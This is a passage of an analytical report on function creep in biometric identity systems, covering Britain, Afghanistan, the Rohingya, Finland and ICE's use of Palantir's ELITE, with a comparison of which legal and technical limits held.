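Estonia's Data Tracker, a service on the state's website, shows citizens which agencies have consulted their data. Agencies exchange data through a system that signs and timestamps each message. A citizen who finds that a police officer has looked them up for no apparent reason can ask why, and the agency must be able to answer. The service covers only the databases that have joined it, and agencies can hide entries that would reveal an investigation.

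Such a log discourages curious officials from looking up neighbours or former partners. It does much less to prevent a new use that the government has authorised, because it would show only that an agency was acting as permitted. It also reveals misuse only after it has happened.

Britain's identity register would also have kept a log. The 2006 Act required each person's entry to record each time officials passed on information without that person's consent, and allowed the register to record other disclosures. A list of every bank, clinic and employer that had checked a card would have revealed much about the holder's life. Critics of Aadhaar made the same objection to its authentication logs. A log therefore needs its own limits on who can read it and how long it is kept.

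### Deletion

Deletion is the only one of these measures that rules out every later use of a record, including unforeseen ones, but it is harder to carry out than to order. The Dutch rule changed in June 2011, and Donner wanted all the removal methods that the security company Fox-IT had recommended to be in operation before 1 October 2012, more than a year later. Fox-IT had not examined whether these methods might disrupt the municipal systems that issued passports, so someone else still had to check.

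France shows how an exception for paper copies can undermine the deletion of fingerprints. After protests in 2016, the government let identity card applicants refuse central storage of their fingerprints. A public notice from the Ville de Rochefort-du-Gard (2021), a town in southern France, explains that the digital prints of someone who refuses are kept for no more than 90 days, but a paper copy stays on file for 15 years. The paper copy prevents a mass search by computer, but an investigator can still ask for one person's prints.

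Deleting biometrics from a database also does not delete copies already taken from it. In the French case, the fingerprints and photographs went into a criminal case file, and deleting them from TES would not remove them from that file.

### Police searches of British passport photographs

Britain destroyed a register of 15,000 identity card holders in 2011 but kept tens of millions of passport photographs. At the time, the photographs were mainly useful for checking an applicant against their earlier picture. Better face recognition has since made it practical to search them all.

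Police forces can ask the Home Office to run a suspect's picture against the passport database. Home Office figures published by the campaign groups Privacy International and Big Brother Watch in August 2025 show 2 such searches in 2020 and 417 in 2023. Searches of the separate immigration database rose from 16 in 2023 to 102 in 2024. These numbers are small for a country with more than 40 police forces and do not suggest routine trawling. The figures do not include how many searches found the right person.

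The groups objected that the Home Office had started the searches without telling the public or Parliament, and that no law specifically provided for them. On those facts, this is one of the clearest cases of function creep in Europe. Parliament had at least voted on the 2006 Act, which listed crime prevention among the register's purposes, but passport holders got no such notice. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework for police face recognition.

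### Britain's new digital ID

On 26 September 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a national digital ID. People would carry it on their phones, and it would contain their name, date of birth, nationality or immigration status, and a photograph. Nobody would have to show it to the police on demand, but by the end of the parliament, which can run until 2029, anyone starting a new job would need it to prove their right to work. The government argued mainly that this would make illegal work harder, and also promised easier access to public services.

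Nearly three million people signed a petition against the plan. In January 2026 the government dropped the central requirement. Employers would still have to run digital right-to-work checks, but workers could use other documents, such as a passport with a chip or an electronic visa.

Employers may still ask everybody for the digital ID, as Indian banks did with Aadhaar. Keeping the ID on a phone gives the holder some control over what a landlord or an employer sees, much as a chip does, but it does not settle where the data is stored. The government has to check each applicant against some record before it issues the ID, and it already holds the passport photographs and immigration records it would need.

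## Afghanistan and the Rohingya: biometric records in other hands

Limits on how a record may be used work only while someone can enforce them on its holder. When the Taliban took over the Afghan state in August 2021, they also took over databases that foreign governments had paid for. In 2018 Bangladesh began sending details of Rohingya refugees to Myanmar, the country they had fled. These details included data that the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, had helped to collect.

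### What the Afghan systems held

The United States and its allies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Afghan databases over two decades, according to the Associated Press report *U.S.-built databases, biometric data a potential tool of the Taliban* (Bajak, 2021). Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (March 2022) examined six systems. The table combines the two accounts.

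| System | Purpose | Contents | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military handheld scanners (HIIDE) | Finding insurgents; vetting Afghans who worked for the US | Iris scans, fingerprints, photographs, personal details | Taliban captured some |
| Afghan police and army biometric database (AABIS) | Keeping insurgents out of the security forces | 8.5 million records, including civilians | Erased before the US left, according to a Pentagon engineer |
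| Army and police payroll (APPS) | Preventing payroll fraud | More than 700,000 people, with relatives' names | Accounts conflict |
| National identity records, including the e-Tazkira card | Identity cards, passports, driving licences | Irises and fingerprints of about 9 million people; card records also list ethnicity, religion and profession | Left behind |
| Civil service register | Preventing fraud | Biometrics of 420,000 government employees | Left behind |
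| Supreme Court payroll | Paying judges | Biometrics, home addresses, car number plates | Judges believe the Taliban use it |

The handheld scanners fed a central Pentagon database with records on at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan. The Pentagon created the database to identify possible threats, but it also held records on Afghans who applied for jobs on American bases or worked on US-funded projects. In a guide, the US military told commanders to enrol everyone living in their area. According to Brookings' *The enduring risks posed by biometric identification systems*, the scanners also helped check whether Afghan soldiers on the payroll were turning up for duty. The system had therefore spread well beyond suspected insurgents before the Taliban captured any of it.

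The payroll system addressed the problem of "ghost soldiers", who existed only on paper so that someone could collect their wages. The Pentagon spent $64.8 million on it, according to SIGAR's *DOD'S Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022), an audit by the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction. To exclude invented soldiers, the system had to identify the real ones, so the Taliban could use the same records, unaltered, to find them.

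### What the Taliban obtained

The Intercept reported in August 2021 that the Taliban had seized HIIDE devices, citing a special operations official and three former US military personnel. EFF notes that some sources thought the devices would be of limited use because the data was stored remotely. But two members of the US military told Human Rights Watch that even the newer model kept local profiles of people working on US projects in the area. Each device could hold at least several thousand profiles, which included the US agency a person worked for. If they are right, the captured devices were most likely to hold records of the people most at risk from the Taliban.

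The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Control and Accountability of DoD Biometric Data Collection Technologies* (2023) dates the end of HIIDE's service to 2015, but Human Rights Watch's sources described the devices as still in use in 2021. Both accounts could be partly right if some scanners stayed in Afghanistan after their official retirement.

Accounts of the payroll system conflict more directly. An unnamed former official told a journalist that the Taliban had access to it. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell and believed the US had taken the servers out of the country. The adviser's account is more specific but second-hand, and the US government did not confirm it.

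It is also unclear whether the payroll system could retrieve biometrics. Two contractors told Bajak that it could query scans held in AABIS, and Human Rights Watch says the two systems were integrated in early 2021, but SIGAR found no electronic connection between them. If the Pentagon did erase AABIS, anyone who got into the payroll system afterwards might have found names and family details but no fingerprints to search.

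### Confirmed and feared use

Donors had several years' warning before 2021 that the Taliban used biometrics to select victims. Journalists reported in 2016 and 2017 that fighters had scanned bus passengers and executed those they identified as members of the security forces.

The best evidence from after the takeover is a former military commander's testimony to Human Rights Watch. He said Taliban forces raided his house in November 2021, held him for 12 days and scanned his fingerprints and irises with a HIIDE device, which he recognised from his own training. They told him they would kill him if it confirmed that he had been in the military. The device found no match, and they released him. On his account, the Taliban had a working scanner and were prepared to kill based on its result. The lack of a match also suggests that they did not have the army's full biometric records, at least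 on that device.

The evidence for other cases is weaker. Members of a Telegram group for judges said fingerprints had helped the Taliban identify a judge who was trying to renew his passport in Bamiyan. U4's *Biometric data* (2022), a post on an anti-corruption blog, presents this as an established case of tracing someone through a payroll database, which is more than the Telegram messages support. Another judge said Taliban members had searched for her at her mother's home, an address she believed was only in the Supreme Court's system. If she was right, this was misuse of a payroll record, but not of biometrics. A Taliban commander told a news site that his unit was using scanners to access national databases, though he had an obvious interest in frightening people.

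Human Rights Watch documented the killing or enforced disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces between 15 August and 31 October 2021. The figure does not show how the Taliban found them. Neighbours could have identified many of them, and the commander described fighters at roadside checkpoints checking people against printed lists of names and photographs.

A year after the takeover, a Human Rights Watch researcher told Dawn that the Taliban were checking fingerprints and irises at checkpoints, so people in hiding could not go out. Dawn also interviewed Sadaf, who had worked at the attorney general's office for more than 25 years. She burned her papers on the day Kabul fell. A week later, men who knew where she had worked searched her home, and she and her family had been moving between safe houses ever since. The fear of being scanned was enough to control how she lived.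 The article overstates Human Rights Watch's findings when it says the group had confirmed Taliban control of the payroll and police systems, since the group's report left several of those questions open.

### How Rohingya data reached Myanmar

More than 800,000 Rohingya have fled or been driven from Myanmar to Bangladesh since 2016. In November 2017 the two governments agreed that Bangladesh would vet refugees for return and Myanmar would then decide whom to accept. In January 2018 UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh, and that June the two began registering refugees jointly, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) describes.

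Staff recorded each family's place of origin and relatives abroad and took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Refugees over the age of 12 then received a Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other aid. UNHCR shared much of the data with Bangladesh, which used it in the lists it sent to Myanmar.

By early 2021 Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names to Myanmar, with biometric and other data for each person. Myanmar agreed to take back about 42,000 of these people, or 5%. Not all of the data came from UNHCR. The agency said it had no part in drawing up the lists, but that those from 2019 onwards used non-digital versions of the joint registration data, such as thumbprint images. This format offers little protection because officials can scan a clear thumbprint and make a template from it. According to Liang (2026), in *Myanmar's digital ID strategy comes amid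 a fraught landscape*, Myanmar is also building a biometric national identity system during a civil war. Its government may therefore soon be able to make such templates routinely.

Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees. All but one said staff had told them to register for the card to get aid, without mentioning Myanmar. Three of them learned only after giving their data that it might be used for repatriation. One man later noticed that his English-language receipt had a box for sharing data with Myanmar, and that someone had ticked "yes" without asking him. Only three of the 24 could read English. The one refugee whom staff asked for consent said he did not think he could refuse and still get the card.

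UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. It said that staff had asked every refugee separately about sharing their data for aid in Bangladesh and about sharing it with Myanmar, and that people who refused to share it with Myanmar still got a card. According to UNHCR, the vast majority agreed, but it did not say how many refused. It argued that sharing the data protected the refugees' right to return, because most had no papers proving they came from Myanmar. It said it had found no harm to anyone, but accepted that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases.

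The argument about the right to return is a serious one, since a refugee whom Myanmar does not recognise may never be able to go home, but it does not settle whether people consented. Twenty-four interviews cannot show what happened to hundreds of thousands of people, but UNHCR's own conduct supports the refugees' account. In November 2018, while refugees were protesting against the registration, an official told Reuters that the registration was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later said the quotation lacked context. Staff also admitted that they had not discussed specific risks with refugees before registering them.

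UNHCR's policy required a data protection impact assessment before it made such an agreement. It carried out several risk assessments but not a full impact assessment, and Human Rights Watch found no sign that these covered Bangladesh's forced returns of Rohingya in the 1970s and 1990s. In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, the writer Zara Rahman says she warned in 2017 that biometric registration could lead to refugees being repatriated against their will.

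By mid-2021 Bangladesh had not forced any Rohingya in the camps to return. But 21 of the people interviewed had learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and all 21 had gone into hiding in other camps. One was also on a Myanmar list of suspected militants and feared that his clearance was a trap. Kenya had also used refugee records for a purpose that many of those registered did not expect, to refuse identity cards to its own citizens.

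### Why legal limits did not carry over

Purpose limitation depends on a court or regulator that the data holder must obey. Afghanistan had no data protection law, and Human Rights Watch thinks one might have led to better practices before 2021. But no Afghan judge could have enforced it against the Taliban afterwards, and some judges were in hiding from them. The US Privacy Act did not help either, because it does not cover most foreigners.

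Ordinary ownership rules may have favoured the Taliban. A UN Development Programme employee told Human Rights Watch that the data belonged to the Afghan government, and that the Taliban therefore now had a right of access to all of it. Access controls tied to an office have the same weakness when someone new takes it over. One judge heard that the Taliban had ordered a court administrator to hand over his password to a database of criminal cases.

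In the Rohingya case, UNHCR was bound by its own policy, and Bangladesh was bound by an agreement that neither UNHCR nor Bangladesh has published. The policy and the agreement gave the refugees no way to control what Myanmar did with its copy of their data.

### Measures that survive a change of control

Collecting less data is the most dependable protection, because it needs no action in an emergency. Some Afghans limited the data themselves by hiding their occupations. A former deputy commander told the identity card office that he was a farmer, and five of the six judges whom Human Rights Watch interviewed had hidden their profession. But they could not disguise their fingerprints, and the judges could not hide their profession from the payroll that paid them.

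An earlier police payroll, from 2007, held names, ranks and bank details but no biometrics. Adding them to combat fraud was reasonable, but the newer system did not deliver much of the promised control. SIGAR found about $232 million in questionable salary payments, partly because the Pentagon calculated many salaries outside the system. It also found 7,100 duplicate identity numbers in 175,195 records. In September 2026 the US research organisation RAND warned that security biometrics and digital ID can become tools for targeting people (Kimery, 2026, *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting*). According to the article's summary, security agencies should justify their need for such technology before they acquire it. The Afghan payroll would probably have passed a test based only on need, so an agency should also have to explain what would happen if an enemy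 captured the data.

Encryption can protect data that an agency has to collect, provided the key is kept elsewhere. Suppose a scanner holds 5,000 encrypted profiles, and a server abroad sends it a new key each day to replace the one that expires. If a soldier reports the scanner lost, the server stops sending keys, and within a day the captors can no longer read the profiles. However, a patrol that has no connection for more than a day can't read its own records either, and captors could force an operator to log in before anyone reports the loss.

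The same arrangement is harder to apply to a national identity system. The new government inherits any keys kept in the country, but if a foreign donor holds them, the state cannot issue a passport without that donor's cooperation. Keeping only part of the data abroad is more practical. A German company kept the biometric records used to verify Afghan voters in 2019, although Bajak reports that full printouts of the voter register were made. Storing fingerprints only on each card's chip would not protect a soldier carrying the card at a checkpoint.

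Remote deletion works only if the device connects to a network after its owner has lost it, and a careful captor will keep it offline. Erasing data or cutting off access before the handover is safer. William Graves, an engineer in the Pentagon's biometrics programme, told Bajak that the whole of AABIS was wiped before the US withdrawal. The national identity records would have been harder to destroy because Afghans needed them for passports, licences and bank loans, and few people in government seem to have planned for their destruction. On 3 August 2021, twelve days before Kabul fell, the government was still promoting its biometric records of civil servants on a website. In a letter dated ten days after the city fell, thirty-seven digital rights groups called for the identity system to be shut down and, where possible, erased.

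None of these technical measures would have stopped the Rohingya transfer, because Bangladesh was an authorised holder of the data and sent it deliberately. Human Rights Watch recommends keeping registration for aid separate from collecting data for repatriation. Refugees could then refuse to give data for repatriation without fearing that they would lose food aid.

### US rules on encrypting and wiping devices

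Pentagon policy has required encryption of sensitive data on mobile devices since 2007, but its directive on biometrics did not say whether this covered biometric scanners. In 2023 the DoD Inspector General found that some units still had unencrypted scanners and that HIIDE devices had never been encrypted. Units also did not have to certify that they had wiped a scanner before disposing of it. The Inspector General recommended encryption standards, compulsory wiping and records to prove it, and the responsible official expected a revised directive by the end of 2024.

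Congress then required the update in the defence authorisation act for 2025, with a deadline of 180 days. The Pentagon had still not published it in April 2026, well after the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Biometric Technologies and Global Security* (2026). The wiping rules would apply when a unit disposes of a scanner, but protecting the data on a scanner that the enemy captures in working order would depend on the encryption standard.

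## Which limits held across the cases

A ban on a central database, a compulsory impact assessment and an order to wipe a scanner all restrict how officials can reuse biometric records, but some have worked better than others. The table compares the main cases and adds Finland, where the police have wanted for years to search the passport register.

| System | Original purpose | Added use | How the change came | Limit in force | Result |
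|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: Aadhaar | Welfare | Tax, banking, phones, private identity checks | Statutes, rules, circulars, near-universal enrolment | Supreme Court judgment of 2018 | Duty to link phones and bank accounts ended; companies regained access |
| Kenya: Huduma Namba and Maisha Namba | General identity register | None before the rulings | – | Impact assessment | Courts delayed the rollout, then let it continue |
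| Kenya: refugee records | Aid | Refusing identity cards | Official practice | None until a 2025 court order | Many citizens lacked papers for years |
| Jamaica | General identity register | None before the ruling | – | Constitutional right to privacy | Court voided the law; Parliament passed a voluntary scheme |
| Eurodac | Deciding which country handles an asylum claim | Policing, deportation, visa checks | New laws | Conditions on police access | Few police searches, but more purposes |
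| US: border photographs | Checking travellers | Identifying people on the street | Executive decision | Internal privacy review | Agents use the app widely |
| US: SAVE | Checking immigrants' benefit claims | Checking voters' citizenship | Presidential order and agency agreement | Privacy Act | Court voided the change; Supreme Court suspended that order |
| Britain: identity register | Identity cards | None | – | Destruction under a 2010 Act | No records left to reuse |
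| Britain: passport photographs | Passports | Police face searches | Home Office decision | No specific law | 417 searches in 2023 |
| Netherlands: fingerprints | Passports | Criminal investigation (planned) | Rules that never took effect | Deletion at handover | Municipalities keep no lasting copy |
| Germany: passport photographs | Passports | Automatic retrieval by police and intelligence services | New law | Ban on a national database | Retrieval by name, but no national search by face |
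| France: TES | Passports and identity cards | Identifying suspects | Decree and general investigative powers | One-way link from names to biometrics | Police work from lists of names |
| Afghanistan | Payroll, vetting, identity cards | Finding former soldiers and officials | Change of control | None that bound the Taliban | Taliban captured some data; extent disputed |
| Rohingya refugees | Registration for aid | Vetting for return to Myanmar | Data-sharing agreement and transfer | UNHCR policy | Bangladesh sent at least 830,000 names |
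| Finland | Passports and identity cards | Police searches (proposed) | Government bill | Constitution | Bill still fell short in June 2026 |

### Four routes to a new use

Some systems gain new uses through a new law. Eurodac is the clearest example, and Germany's parliament also added a use for passport photographs this way in 2017. Opponents can read the bill and argue against it before the vote. Because the legislature can rewrite a system's purposes, only a higher law can stop it from adding new ones, as when France's constitutional court struck down the biometric file in 2012.

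Governments can also act by executive decision, which is quicker and often less visible. The two American expansions, the French decree and the British passport searches all began this way. *Biometric Digital-ID in Africa* (Sesan and Roberts, 2025) compares ten countries and describes how Liberia's government used executive orders to extend its identity system beyond what the legislation covered. In Argentina, a campaign group complained that a biometric decree had bypassed legislative debate, according to Privacy International's *Identity Policies*. Courts can overrule such decisions, but usually only after the system is running, as with the new SAVE, which ran for 13 months before a judge voided it.

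A voluntary system can become unavoidable without anyone making a decision that a court could review. Larkin and DiResta found fairly high uptake in the seven countries they compared, whether or not the law required people to have the ID. Pakistan's ID is officially optional, but people need it for all government services and to open a bank account. After the government launched a cash-transfer programme tied to the ID, the number of adults receiving an ID rose by 72% within four years. Japan had more trouble persuading people, and by 2023 only 77% of the population had applied for its card. The government then replaced health insurance cards with the ID card and began adding driving licences to it. Liang (2026), in *Malaysia and MyDigital ID*, describes a similar change in Malaysia, and Sesan and Roberts describe one in Egypt and Ethiopia. A law that makes enrolment voluntary does little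 to prevent this unless offices must also accept other documents.

A change of control differs from these routes because the new holder may not recognise the old rules. The Taliban took over whole systems, while Myanmar received a copy of data that Bangladesh still holds.

A system can also expand by more than one route. Aadhaar spread through statutes and circulars, and then because so many people were enrolled. A court ruling against a circular therefore left the other two routes open.

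### Finland's passport register

The Finnish police keep the face images and fingerprints that people give for passports and identity cards. Biometric Update's *Finland inches towards granting wider access to biometric data to police* reports that these registers cover about four million people and that the police lobbied for years for wider access without much success. Of the central databases in the table, this one has probably stayed closest to its original purpose.

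The main obstacle in Finland has been Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, whose members check bills against the constitution. A 2014 ministry study found that the committee considered it impermissible to use these fingerprints in criminal investigations, according to Biometric Update's *Finland considers using biometrics from civil, travel registries to investigate major crimes*. Under the committee's settled practice, Parliament may allow only precise and minor exceptions to the purpose for which an authority collected sensitive data. The new use must not become the register's main use, or even a significant one.

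In 2025 the Finnish government proposed letting the police check a picture or fingerprint from a case against the registers. It argued that images and video had become more important in investigations, and that passport pictures would add a lot to the suspects' pictures the police already used (the government's *Answers to questions about biometric data regulation*). One example was a person seen on security camera footage whom the police know to be in mortal danger but cannot identify.

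In its April 2026 opinion, the Finnish Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee (*Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 24/2026 vp*, 2026) accepted that these were weighty reasons but said the bill could not pass as an ordinary law without major changes. The list of offences included some with a maximum sentence of one year in prison, and the committee wanted it cut to especially serious crimes and those closely tied to state security. It also required an independent body to approve each comparison in advance, and the police to tell the person afterwards so that they could go to court.

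Another parliamentary committee redrafted the bill and gave the decision to a legally trained official at the National Police Board. On 22 June 2026, the Constitutional Law Committee found in its second opinion, *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 50/2026 vp* (2026), that this official was not independent of the executive, so the bill still did not meet the conditions. Eurodac's rules are looser on independence, because the authority that checks a police request can belong to the same organisation as the detectives.

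Finland's record is imperfect evidence because it shows what the law allowed, and nobody has published an audit of what the police did. The limit is also loosening. The committee once ruled out use in criminal investigations, but in 2024 it accepted limited exceptions for especially serious crimes, and in 2026 it told the government how to write an acceptable bill.

### How the limits rank

The most dependable limit in these cases was not holding the data. The next was not storing it centrally, followed by prior assessments that courts enforce, statutory purpose limits, conditions on access and, last, internal policy. The limits are ranked by whether they stopped a use that officials wanted and whether they lasted when governments or laws changed.

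Britain's destroyed identity register supports ranking destruction first among the limits, because no later government can search it, whatever law Parliament passes. But Britain is also the best counterexample, because it kept its passport photographs, and police can now have them searched using facial recognition. Destroying one database does little if another holds much the same information. Promising not to collect data is also easy when nobody wants it, as with DNA in Kenya, which the government had already said it would not take.

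Having no central store protects people from mass searches, but keeping copies in many places gives an enemy more chances to obtain them. Germany has no central store of passport photographs, so searching them all by face would require a large and visible project, not just a change of policy. In Afghanistan, scanners held thousands of profiles locally, so captors could use a device without reaching the central database.

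Requiring a risk assessment before launch has a shorter record. Kenya's High Court halted both the Huduma card and its successor because the government had not done this assessment. The successor soon resumed, so the requirement delayed the project but did not prevent it. Enforcing the requirement also depends on someone suing. Only two of the ten African countries that Sesan and Roberts compared had assessed the risks before launching their systems.

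Statutory purpose limits rank lower mainly because of the US Privacy Act. The SAVE overhaul went ahead even though the department's own staff had recorded that it broke the Act, and the court order against it lasted about three months. Botswana's case also supports the lower ranking. The country passes all of Sesan and Roberts' rule-of-law tests, including one for a mechanism against "mission creep", their term for function creep. Yet its national ID became necessary for registering a SIM card and verifying voters, and oversight was inadequate, according to the study itself. Six of the ten countries studied had no mechanism against function creep.

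Finland is the strongest case for ranking purpose limits higher. Its limit is based on the constitution, and a committee outside the police applies it before a bill becomes law. If every purpose limit worked this way, purpose limits would rank above prior assessment. Under both the Finnish limit and the Kenyan rulings, someone outside the executive could block the new use before it began. This outside check probably matters more than whether the rule concerns purposes or assessments.

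Conditions on access can work well for years, and the small number of police searches in Eurodac is the best evidence for ranking them higher. They rank low partly because, in the French letterbox case, the police identified a suspect through a series of requests that each fitted the system's design. Legislators can also relax conditions easily, as the EU's did in 2024 when they let police search Eurodac by name.

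Internal policy held least well, because the organisation that wants the new use can usually waive it. UNHCR agreed to share Rohingya data without first doing the full impact assessment its own rules called for. One exception is the Indian identity authority's choice not to offer searches by fingerprint alone, which has lasted since 2010.

### The case for collecting once

Reusing identity data has benefits, and refusing to reuse it can hurt people. A state that has already verified people's identities can avoid paying to verify them again, catch those who claim twice, and quickly reach those in need.

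During the Covid-19 pandemic, countries that could cross-check applicants against existing databases reached 51% of their population on average with emergency aid, compared with 16% in countries that could not, according to the World Bank's *COVID-19 crisis showed future G2P payments should be digital. Here's why*. Thailand asked applicants for a national ID number and a few basic details, checked them against other databases, and quickly approved more than half of the working-age population. In the Philippines, local officials had to collect data from 18 million households. Payments were late, and at least 5% of the entries were duplicates.

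Savings are the other main argument. The World Bank's *Public Sector Savings and Revenue from Identification Systems* (2018) collects these examples:

- Malawi saved about $44 million before its 2019 elections by using the national ID for voter registration instead of issuing a separate voter card.
- Uganda reportedly saved $6.9 million in less than a year by checking civil servants against the national ID database and removing 4,664 "ghost workers".
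- Thailand saved between $29.7 million and $59.4 million by checking claimants of a cash transfer against tax, employment and other records.

A modest saving is enough to justify an identity system. Gelb, an economist at the Center for Global Development, put typical spending on public salaries, pensions, transfers and subsidies in poor countries at 10–15% of GDP, and estimated that cutting fraud and leakage by about 1% would cover an ID programme's running costs. If that means 1% of this spending, the saving would be 0.1–0.15% of GDP a year.

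These numbers are uncertain. The World Bank describes its 2018 figures as indications, not precise estimates. For Argentina, which linked its registers through a common number, Desai of the World Bank gives savings of about $143 million, while Gelb gives $104 million at a cost of $10 million. Gelb also conceded that there was "relatively little hard data on benefits". The Covid comparison comes from *The Role of Digital in the COVID-19 Social Assistance Response*, which covers 178 programmes in 85 countries and combines administrative data with anecdotal evidence. It compares averages, but countries with good databases probably also have more money and better administrations, which would have helped them even without the databases.

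Advocates of digital public infrastructure (shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange) have started to fund better research. Co-Develop (2024), a fund that promotes such systems, cites a field experiment in Malawi in which biometric identification improved loan repayment by over 40%. Co-Develop also paid for a pilot in three countries. In Bangladesh, the researchers matched people who used digital ID, payments and related services with similar people who did not. Users scored 4.8 points higher on a welfare index that runs roughly from 0 to 100, though the difference could reflect something the matching missed. The pilot's report, GDN's *Assessing the Socioeconomic Impacts of Digital Public Infrastructure*, acknowledges "limited empirical evidence" of the effects.

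The strongest evidence in the World Bank's collection comes from the Andhra Pradesh smartcards, which reduced leakage in pensions and public works wages. But the state issued those cards to make the payments, so the evidence supports using biometric checks, not reusing old records. The same is true of the loan experiment in Malawi.

Savings estimates can also hide losses. Jharkhand's government claimed credit for cancelling "fake" ration cards, but most of them belonged to real families. A figure like Uganda's is convincing only if someone has checked who the removed workers were. Linking records spreads mistakes too. In Japan, officials linked more than 7,400 people's numbers to the wrong health information.

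The Philippines sped up its national ID after trouble with emergency aid. That does not fit the claim in Roberts's *The problem with digital-IDs* (2026) that governments often introduce biometric IDs only to serve companies and surveillance agencies. The World Bank's *Global Digital Public Infrastructure Program* (2026) reports that processing a benefit in the Philippines now takes one day instead of four, although the bank supports these systems and is reporting on its own programme.

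But the examples do not support unlimited reuse. Thailand checked whether applicants qualified for aid, which is very different from letting the police search a welfare database by face. A government could get most of the measured benefits while limiting exchanges to named programmes and banning searches by biometrics alone. Some limits would still cost money. Austria's separate numbers for each area of government make cross-checks slower, and a country without a central biometric database will find it harder to catch people who enrol twice. How much fraud this would allow depends on the country. In Jharkhand, where few households were fictitious, it would probably have allowed little.

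### Weaknesses in the evidence

Most of these cases are known because something went wrong and a leaked email or lawsuit left a record. Nobody has a reason to write about a database that officials use as promised for thirty years. Research has the same bias. *It all happened so slowly* (Dahl and Sætnan, 2009) studies how to control function creep in forensic DNA databases, but starts from databases where creep had already happened. The table therefore cannot show how often biometric systems acquire new uses. A better study would pick databases when they are created and record every use ten years later.

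Sesan and Roberts come closer to a neutral sample, because they chose countries that earlier research had neglected rather than ones with known scandals. Their choice also depended on where they could find researchers, and a digital rights network coordinated the work. Some of their scores are hard to reconcile with their text. For example, they write that no country assessed high-risk uses separately, but in their table Botswana and Senegal pass that test.

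There are also too few cases to separate the effects of the different limits. Each place in the ranking is based on two or three examples, and most countries had several limits at once. Germany bans a national database and also has purpose rules, courts and regulators, any of which might explain why no national face search exists. The periods differ too, since Finland's limit has lasted more than a decade and the Kenyan halt of December 2023 lasted about two months. One new law in Finland or Germany could change the ranking.

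Politics is the hardest influence to separate out. Britain destroyed its register after an election brought in a government that opposed it. Roberts recounts that people there had resisted identity cards in 1989 and 2005, and did so again in 2025. The Act that ordered the destruction carried out a decision that voters and ministers had already made. The same may be true of Finland, where a committee of politicians upholds the limit. Strong limits may therefore partly reflect public resistance to reuse, and a government that copied the British or Finnish rules in a country without that resistance could get a weaker result.

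## How AI in government changes the reuse of data

Several of the limits described so far worked partly because reusing records took effort. Officials needed a common number, a new search function or a long software project. AI reduces that effort, and governments now use it to help decide whom to arrest and whose benefit claim to check.

### Immigration enforcement: ELITE

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses. Law enforcement was the most common use in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counts more than 200 active uses, almost 37% more than in July 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) added 25 of them, including three products from the data-analytics company Palantir. Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics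 underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* cites three campaign groups that put the total at 238 and say DHS kept more than 60 others on an internal list.

Palantir's ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement) gives ICE officers a map of people they might deport, a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the person's current address, 404 Media's *'ELITE'* reported in January 2026. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said that every deportation officer's phone has the app. One officer said that new recruits could open it before passing a full background check. A senior ICE official said in May that Palantir's systems put a list of about 20 million people on officers' phones, according to 404 Media's *ICE Agents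 Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*.

In its inventory, DHS describes ELITE as a much more modest tool that uses generative AI to pull information from documents such as warrants and produces only addresses in a standard format ("normalized address data"). DHS therefore decided that ELITE was not "high-impact", a category that would have required more testing and oversight. It made the same decision about 45 other active uses that federal rules presume to be high-impact, and accepted the label for 51.

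An ICE official's sworn testimony in Oregon is hard to reconcile with that description. According to EFF, agents there used ELITE to decide where to carry out deportation sweeps, and its data included records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) describes agents using ELITE to find "target rich" areas. The description and the testimony could both be literally true, since the software may output only addresses. But when those addresses appear on a map of possible targets, they influence which doors agents knock on.

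Palantir told EFF that ICE uses ELITE to find particular people, such as those with a final deportation order or serious criminal charges. Palantir called its role "data integration" and said that data-sharing agreements and the Privacy Act govern the sharing. ICE does have an agreement covering Medicaid data, but the public learned of it from the Associated Press, and Fortune (2026) reports that the documents came out only through a lawsuit. Someone who gave an address to get medical care was unlikely to know that immigration agents might use it, so this reuse fits Koops's definition of function creep well.

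ICE's main evidence that the system works is its arrest rate. FedScoop's *ICE work with AI agents is minimal, CIO says* (2026) quotes Matthew Elliston, an assistant director, as saying that agents make an arrest at four out of five locations the system identifies, compared with about 30% under the agency's earlier in-house system. An improvement that large would explain why officers use it. But Elliston's measure was whether agents "walk out with somebody in handcuffs", which does not show whether they arrested the person they were looking for. In an area chosen because many possible targets live there, agents could often arrest someone else.

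ELITE, a tool for finding deportable immigrants, may also be gaining a use unrelated to deportation. In July 2026 ICE's investigative branch recorded that voter data from six states was "pending Palantir entry into ELITE", according to internal documents described in *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel's Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026). An ICE laboratory had first "enriched" the data, which usually means merging it with other datasets. ICE received 50.6 million voter records from the Justice Department, and a DHS official received another 48.4 million from other sources. The two sets may overlap, but *Records show ICE reviewed tens of millions of voter records* (Cohen, Herb and Sneed, 2026) also describes a search on this scale. The internal documents do not confirm that anyone finished loading the voter data, which is almost all about citizens, into ELITE.

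### Risk scores for benefit claims

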